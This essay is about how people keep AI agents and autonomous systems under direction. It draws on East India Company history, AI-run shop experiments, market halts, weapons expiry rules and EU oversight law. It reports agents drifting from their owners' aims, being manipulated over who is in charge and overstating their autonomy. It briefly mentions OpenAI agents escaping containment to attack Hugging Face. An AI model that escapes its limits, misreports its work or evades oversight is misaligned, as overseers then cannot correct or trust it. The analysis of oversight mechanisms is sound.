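The basic problem is old. The Company's history shows that people can direct a distant operation for generations if their aims are steady and they control the money. It also shows how their subordinates can make lasting policy when events move quickly and the results are hard to undo.

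The retailer's managers have some advantages over the directors. An agent can send them a question in a second, so the delay comes from their own review process. The agents also don't stand to profit personally from refunds.

In other ways, the managers are in a worse position than the Company's directors. The Company had a few hundred civilian employees in India for much of the eighteenth century, whereas the agents make 50,000 decisions a day. The Company's employees also quarrelled and wrote to London to complain about each other, which gave the directors information they would otherwise have lacked. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less likely to report each other's. They also have no career or trading privilege to lose. The managers can replace a model that misbehaves, but they can't count on the threat of replacement to deter it as it might deter a clerk.

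### Shops run by AI agents

Small businesses run by AI agents give some evidence of how well agents keep to a stated purpose. Anthropic ran the vending-machine experiment at its office with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent was told to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system, while people at Andon Labs refilled the fridge.

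Claudius lost money in the first month partly because it didn't reliably do what its purpose plainly required, even when it recognised the reason to. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

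Customers also made part of the policy. One asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which started a fashion for "specialty metal items" that Claudius often sold below cost. Another suggested taking pre-orders, and Claudius set up a service for them. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from the model's training to be helpful, which made it more eager to oblige customers than a shopkeeper should be. If so, helpfulness led Claudius away from its owners' instructions, as greed had led the East India Company's employees.

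A later report with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, when most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a procedure requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. Claudius already had a purpose, and this rule helped it keep to that purpose. But Anthropic changed several things at once, and its staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much the procedure contributed.

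Anthropic placed an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash above Claudius. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though each one gave up the full price of an item. Anthropic concluded that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both used the same underlying model. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

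Staff also changed who Claudius thought was in charge. During a vote on a name for the AI manager, they persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that many colleagues had backed one suggestion. It ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to reverse this. A clear purpose does little for the owners if customers can convince the agent that someone else owns the business.

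In 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Luna, which also uses a Claude model, in charge of a whole shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna's only parameters were to spend less than the $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the goods and hired two people. It failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, but got one of them to come in at the last minute.

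Interim policies can also be forgotten. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. One of the founders thought a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

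People made or prompted the most important decisions about this worker, although Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the shop opened, Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to own the outcomes. The claim about daily decisions may well be true, but readers can't check it from the post. The claim about owning the outcomes is more doubtful, since Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff.

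The post also restates the shop's aim, describing the "real experiment" as whether an AI can build something that matters to a neighbourhood, and mentions a book club and deals with local artists. These might be good ways to attract customers, or the agent might have begun to replace the owners' purpose with a more appealing one. A post answering sceptics online isn't enough to tell which. The shop had made no profit by August and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a local newspaper's report from September.

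Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening in mid-April but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of some of Mona's orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mona had a clear enough purpose but lacked the baristas' knowledge of the kitchen.

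None of these experiments compared the agent with a human manager running a similar shop, and many new shops lose money. Anthropic's staff also tried hard to trick Claudius, which ordinary customers might not do. The results are still a reason to doubt that stating a purpose is enough to make agents keep to it, though the improvement between the two phases at Anthropic suggests that better models and procedures help.

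Profit may also be the wrong measure of whether Luna served its owners. Andon Labs' founders told reporters that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative and wanted to learn what AI agents can and can't do. For that purpose, a forgotten attendance policy is a useful result. But they had told Luna to make a profit, so even an agent that adapted intelligently would have pursued a goal they cared about less.

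## Limits, expiry dates and faster revision as ways to keep direction

Even agents that know a policy's purpose may pursue it badly, so organisations also restrict what agents can do between reviews, or try to speed up the reviews. The case of the faked photographs can be used to test these remedies. Fraudsters start sending the photographs on day 20, and a corrected policy takes effect on day 104. With no remedy, the retailer loses $3.36 million between those dates.

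| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt | Stopping lag | Honest customers wait, sometimes because of a false alarm |
| Cap on how much agents decide | Action rate | Delays on busy days |
| Hold before a decision becomes final | Time available to step in | Everyone affected waits |
| Narrower scope | Harm per case and the kinds of change that matter | More cases for staff |
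| Authority that expires | Longest possible gap between reviews | Work stops if nobody renews it |
| Change approved in advance | Revision lag, for foreseen changes | More preparation |
| Revision by AI | Revision lag, for most changes | People have to direct the reviser |

### Automatic halts

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, later reported that an investment fund had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Because a wave of automatic sell orders was about to push it lower still, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When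 trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The five-second pause gave people almost no time to decide anything. It seems to have helped because it interrupted the selling and let buyers' orders build up. If anyone directed the pause, it was the staff who had chosen its trigger beforehand. An automatic halt is itself a small policy and can go out of date like any other.

Individual shares kept trading during the futures pause. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60% away from the securities' values moments before, including some at a cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. A halt for the whole share market already existed, but it was not triggered because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%.

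US exchanges have used price bands since 2013. During most of the day, shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The band blocks the worst trades immediately, and the pause gives people some time to find out what is happening.

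Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. The pauses made it hard for traders to value funds that held the affected shares, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. A common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, and their selling pushed the index towards the threshold.

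Suppose the retailer's agents stop paying crockery claims once these exceed 6% of a day's requests. The fake claims push the share to 7%, so the agents stop paying on the first day and the retailer loses at most $40,000 to the fraud. But if the managers then need 14 days to bring in a new policy, 35,000 customers with honest crockery claims will have to wait. A lorry-load of smashed plates could trigger the same halt without any fraud. And fraudsters who work out the threshold can keep the share just below 6% and still collect about $20,000 a day.

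### Slowing the agents down

The selling program in the Flash Crash had a pacing rule that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As high-speed traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster, finishing in about 20 minutes. The same fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts. The exchange disputed how much the program contributed to the crash, but the rule clearly did little to limit the pace. A fixed cap of 500 contracts a minute would have spread the sale over two and a half hours, whatever other traders did.

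A cap reduces the daily damage from a stale policy, but not the share of time the policy is stale. It also holds back honest claims along with false ones. If the agents may pay only 2,750 crockery claims a day, 10% more than normal, and they take claims in order of arrival, the cap holds back about 214 of the 1,000 false claims and 536 honest ones. Holding back the false ones saves the retailer only about $8,600 a day. The cap is more useful against a much larger surge of false claims. If claims average $40, the agents can't pay out more than $110,000 a day for crockery, however many false claims arrive.

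Managers can also limit how quickly a new practice spreads. When the agents decide on day 23 that new customers must return their broken crockery, a pacing rule could restrict that procedure to 5% of claims until a manager approves it. Managers could then compare customers who had to return the pieces with customers who didn't, before the warehouse or the website came to depend on the procedure. But pacing makes sense only if managers review the new practice quickly. If the agents were right, the retailer forgoes about $34,000 a day in savings, which comes to $68,000 if a manager answers in two days and $2.3 million if nobody looks until day 90.

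The retailer could delay the payments instead of slowing the decisions. Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks up to 72 extra hours to investigate a payment they suspect is fraudulent. If the retailer held every crockery refund for eight days, the managers who noticed the fraud after a week and acted the next day could cancel the false payments before any money left, which would save the retailer $320,000.

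But honest customers would have to wait for their refunds all year round. If a week's wait costs the retailer $5 per customer, an eight-day hold costs about $14,000 a day, or $5.2 million a year. It would pay for itself only if it stopped more than 16 such frauds a year. Because the fraudsters all use new accounts and only a fifth of honest customers do, holding only refunds to new accounts would cost about $1 million a year, and stopping four frauds a year would justify it.

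Delayed answers also slow down fraudsters, who must wait a week to learn whether a story worked. A slower operation may therefore face less frequent changes.

### Narrowing what agents may decide

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has examined how much a person can decide in advance when using an autonomous weapon. Once activated, the weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to a general description of a target, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user doesn't know exactly what will trigger a strike, or when or where. The committee's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) therefore concludes that, before activation, the user must judge whether every possible strike would be lawful over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for any relevant changes the user can reasonably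 foresee.

She can do this only if few things can change. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and radars. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only during that use, and an hour later it may be carrying a family. A warship is much less likely to lose its military character between the weapon's activation and its strike. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded.

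Managers of other operations can choose a scope in the same way, by asking how quickly the facts behind a decision change as well as how much harm a wrong decision could do. The retailer's agents could settle claims for late parcels, which the courier's records decide, and pass claims for broken crockery to staff. At three minutes each, 2,500 crockery claims a day would take 125 hours, or about 16 full-time clerks. It would be cheaper to let agents pay crockery claims of up to $30 and send the rest to staff, which would still reduce the harm per case.

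A limit on scope also has to work when agents try to exceed it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an environment meant to contain them, so a restriction written only in their instructions would probably have been even less effective.

### Authority that runs out

Limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate restrict how old the user's judgement can be when the weapon strikes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020), in work with the ICRC, observed that autonomy increases the distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, mention the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can circle over an area for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars. Civilians may appear during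 that time, long after someone judged the area safe to attack.

The risk that a strike becomes unlawful during a search depends on the area searched as well as the time. Suppose a change that would make a strike unlawful occurs in the search area once every 24 hours on average. The chance of at least one such change is 4% in an hour and 31% in nine hours. If changes are equally likely everywhere, halving the area halves their average rate, so searching half the area for half of the nine hours cuts the risk from 31% to about 9%.

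Since 2021, the ICRC has called for limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of autonomous weapons' use, and ICRC (2026) repeats the call. A UN group of governmental experts reached provisional agreement on similar measures in December 2025. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) says that states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously. It also says that states should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that the weapon can disable itself.

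These limits are not yet binding. In November 2026, states gave the experts two more years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, as 163 states had urged in a resolution the month before. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the experts had already agreed on elements of an instrument before the conference, so the main dispute was over whether it would be legally binding.

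Binding expiry rules do exist for landmines, an older and simpler autonomous weapon. Under a 1996 protocol, anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must expire without the army having to go back for them. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

The right duration varies, since a weapon that intercepts missiles over an empty sea can run for longer than one that targets vehicles near a town. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose strict human control by default, with exceptions that states agree on for particular weapons and uses, rather than a single standard for all weapons. An expiry time also doesn't replace supervision. The ICRC holds that instructions given beforehand aren't enough, because commanders must still do everything feasible to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. To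 do that, the ICRC says, the operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to step in, and a working means of doing so.

An expiry date takes effect even if nobody acts, whereas the retailer's agents carry on under the old policy if managers skip a scheduled review. If the agents' authority over crockery claims expires every 30 days, those claims then go to staff until someone renews it. In the example, the authority expires on day 30, after ten days of fraud and a loss of $400,000. A fraud that doubled every week could still grow about twentyfold between renewals.

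Renewal can become a habit, however. Under US law a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Each renewal may have been justified, but the deadline alone isn't evidence that anyone thought hard about it. Managers have a strong reason to renew if they would otherwise face 2,500 unpaid claims the next day. Expiry works better if renewal requires evidence, such as a new sample of 300 claims that someone has checked by hand.

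### Review by event or by calendar

With an expiry date, managers review a policy on a fixed day, whether or not anything has changed. They could instead review it when its results go wrong. In 1999 the control engineers Karl Johan Åström and Bo Bernhardsson showed how much this can help in a simple case.

Suppose a policy's error wanders at random, so that its average squared size grows by one unit a day until a review resets it to zero. If managers review the policy every T days, the squared error averages T/2 over time. If they instead review it whenever the error reaches a distance d from zero in either direction, reviews are d² days apart on average and the squared error averages d²/6. The two methods use the same number of reviews on average when d² equals T, and the event-based reviews then leave an average squared error of T/6, a third as large. They do better because a fixed schedule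 uses some reviews when the error is small and leaves large errors uncorrected until the next scheduled date.

The result assumes that managers can see the error all the time and correct it at once, but the retailer's managers see only what they measure. A trigger on crockery claims will miss fraud spread across several products, or a legal change that makes a refusal unlawful without changing the number of claims. Managers who relied on triggers alone might never correct such problems.

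Combining triggers with scheduled reviews is therefore safer. Suppose that triggers catch 80% of changes, that managers respond within three days, and that a new policy still takes 14 days to come into force. Those changes have a lag of 17 days, while the other 20% wait for the scheduled review and have an average lag of 59 days. The overall average is about 25 days, less than half the average with scheduled reviews alone. Triggers also take up managers' time with false alarms, so managers should reserve them for signs that would probably change their decision.

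### Approving changes in advance

Quicker review helps little if each new policy then has to wait for approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, had this problem with AI. A company that significantly changes its device normally has to submit it again, and the review can take months. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. For a device that uses AI, the process works like this:

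1. The company describes the changes it plans to make, such as retraining a sepsis model on newer patient records. They must keep the device within its intended use.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and how users will receive the update and learn about it.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.
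4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of its review of the device.
5. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the company can make these changes without a new submission, provided that they pass the tests. It keeps records of the results. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance gives recommendations, and companies can choose whether to propose a plan.

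A conditional policy, such as the managers' instruction to ask for the broken pieces once crockery claims pass 6%, sets the new answer in advance, whereas a change control plan sets the test that a new answer has to pass. A plan is therefore useful when people know what kind of change they will need but not its details. For the sepsis model that Kopanitsa studied, for example, a plan could have allowed the hospital's supplier to adjust the predicted risks every quarter, provided each new version did better than the old one on the hospital's recent records.

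The retailer's managers could do the same for their test for faked photographs. They could let the software supplier install a new test at any time if it catches 95% of the fakes in a collection of known cases and wrongly rejects fewer than one genuine photograph in 200. Customers rely on the 60-day return period, so it would stay outside the plan. Suppose this cut the time to put a new test into force from 14 days to one. With reviews every 30 days and one change a month, the staleness model estimates that the test would fit 62% of the time, up from 40%.

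The plan's test can also go out of date. If the known cases all come from last year, a new version may catch 95% of last year's fakes and hardly any of this year's. The managers would have approved that version in advance for good reasons, but they would no longer want it if they knew what fraudsters were now doing. They can reduce this danger by requiring recent cases in every test and giving the plan an expiry date.

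### Letting AI revise the policy

A further step is to use AI for the review itself. Rohde proposes a "Governance Twin", a separate layer that monitors an AI system's decisions as they happen, detects gradual drift and lets people intervene. A regulator or an independent body could operate it, or the law could require it inside critical systems. The Twin doesn't control each decision or rewrite the policy. At the retailer, it might alert the managers to the faked photographs on day 21, but they would still have to decide how to respond. The Twin would mainly help people notice problems sooner, though Rohde reports no evaluation of whether it does.

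*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes an Adaptive Governance Intelligence Layer (AGIL). It would find the AI systems in use at a company and score the risk of each interaction. It would then permit, modify or block the interaction, or escalate it to a person, with a target time of under 100 milliseconds. It would also limit how often agents can act and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A final component would identify rules that people often bypass or that produce too many false alarms, look for new threats, and recommend policy changes.

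Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi argue that enforcement must be as fast as the systems it governs. They cite a cyberattack that spread from one computer to others in 27 seconds, too fast for a person to read an alert and withdraw access. That is a good reason to automate the halt, but a weaker reason to automate policy revision, since a slow controller can direct a fast one if the fast one handles the urgent disturbances.

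AGIL's fast enforcement would also not fix a stale policy. If the policy is to pay anyone who sends a convincing photograph, the system would permit a fraudulent payment in a tenth of a second, as the policy requires. Only the component that recommends new rules could help, and only if it recognised the fraud.

Nobody has built a prototype. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi compared the design with three kinds of incident from 2025 and 2026 and estimated that it would detect or stop them in anywhere from under a second to 30 minutes. They present this as a theoretical check. It shows that the parts could in principle address those incidents, but not how many they would miss or how often they would block legitimate work.

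### Who directs the reviser

Suppose the retailer goes beyond both proposals and lets an AI reviser rewrite the crockery rules every night. This removes the human delay for those rules. But the managers now direct the reviser through a policy of their own, such as "keep fraud low without making honest customers wait more than three days", and conditions may change so that this policy no longer matches what they want. They could add a second AI to revise that policy, but then they would have to direct the second AI, and so on. However many revisers they add, the highest policy will be slow to change unless people give up writing it.

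Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi acknowledge this "recursive oversight challenge". They propose that authorised people set the policy definitions, the thresholds and the rules for exceptions, and that AGIL carry them out. This keeps people in charge, but the parts they set are again delayed by the time people take to revise them. The UN experts' provisional text is stricter about weapons. Under it, a system must not be able to change the parameters of its mission significantly without human intervention, even by learning as it operates.

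Defenders of AI-run revision can reply that the delay matters less for an aim than for the rules that serve it, because the aim usually goes out of date more slowly. If the AI keeps the rules in line with the aim, people can direct the whole operation by reviewing the aim every few months, and the regress ends after one step.

This is the right reply when the higher policy depends on fewer and steadier facts, but a policy can sound general and still depend on facts that change. Suppose the managers tell the reviser to keep *detected* fraud below 1% of refunds. That instruction works only as long as the detection method does. When fraudsters learn to fake photographs, the agents detect less fraud, so the reviser sees a good result and may even relax the rules.

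Mistakes in higher-level aims also affect more decisions. Monthly changes that each affect a different 2% of refunds leave about 4% of refunds wrong at any time. If the aim changes only once in five years, but the change affects every refund and takes 59 days to correct, the long-run average is still about 3%, with all the errors falling in those 59 days. Changing aims less often reduces errors only if it outweighs the larger share of decisions that each change affects.

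The managers must also be able to tell when their aim needs revising. If all their information comes from the reviser, a mistaken reviser can report that everything is going well. Asking staff to approve each nightly revision may not solve this. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If tired staff approve revisions without reading them, and the developers train the reviser on these approvals, the training rewards careless revisions. The managers would get better evidence if staff judged a small sample of refunds without seeing the reviser's answers.

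Finally, revising rules faster can make the retailer's circumstances change faster. Fraudsters who face a new rule every morning may automate their own search for weaknesses, and honest customers who can't predict the rules may stop trusting the retailer. Managers who expected to reconsider their aim once in five years may have to do so every few months.

### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act includes a legal duty of human oversight for high-risk systems. A retailer's refund agents would probably fall outside it, but agents that ranked its job applicants would probably fall under it once the postponed duties apply in December 2027. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to:

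- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign the oversight to competent people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to carry out the more complex measures, even though deployers are closest to what the system does.

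For most systems, Article 14 therefore requires that people be able to step in, but doesn't require them to approve each decision. An exception is some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. But the article doesn't set a maximum stopping lag or specify how often anyone must check that the system's instructions still make sense, so a company could have a working stop button and a policy that is months out of date.

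Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that even the stop button will work as intended for AI agents. Someone has to specify in advance which events will trigger an automatic kill switch, which is difficult for agents that work in new situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an agent has done something irreversible. They consider it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that it is technically feasible to halt or reverse its actions.

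The objection is stronger for some actions than for others. A person can press a stop button for reasons nobody specified in advance, if she notices the problem in time. When harm builds up over many small decisions, as it does with the refunds, a halt can prevent most of the harm even though it doesn't reverse what has already been done.

Stopping an agent can also leave work half finished. If someone halts an agent after it has cancelled the retailer's contract with one courier but before it has signed with another, the retailer has no way to deliver parcels. A safer design would let the agent sign the new contract before it halts, or require it to sign before it cancels the old one. Designers have to work out these sequences beforehand, because the person stopping the agent may have only seconds to decide.

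A halt is of little use when a single action does most of the damage, such as deleting the only copy of a company's records, publishing customers' medical details or sending $10 million abroad. The company has to intervene before the action by denying the agent access, delaying the action or asking a person to approve it. Approval is practical if such actions are rare, and someone who sees three requests a day is more likely to read them than someone who sees three hundred. The retailer already handles claims above $1,000 this way.
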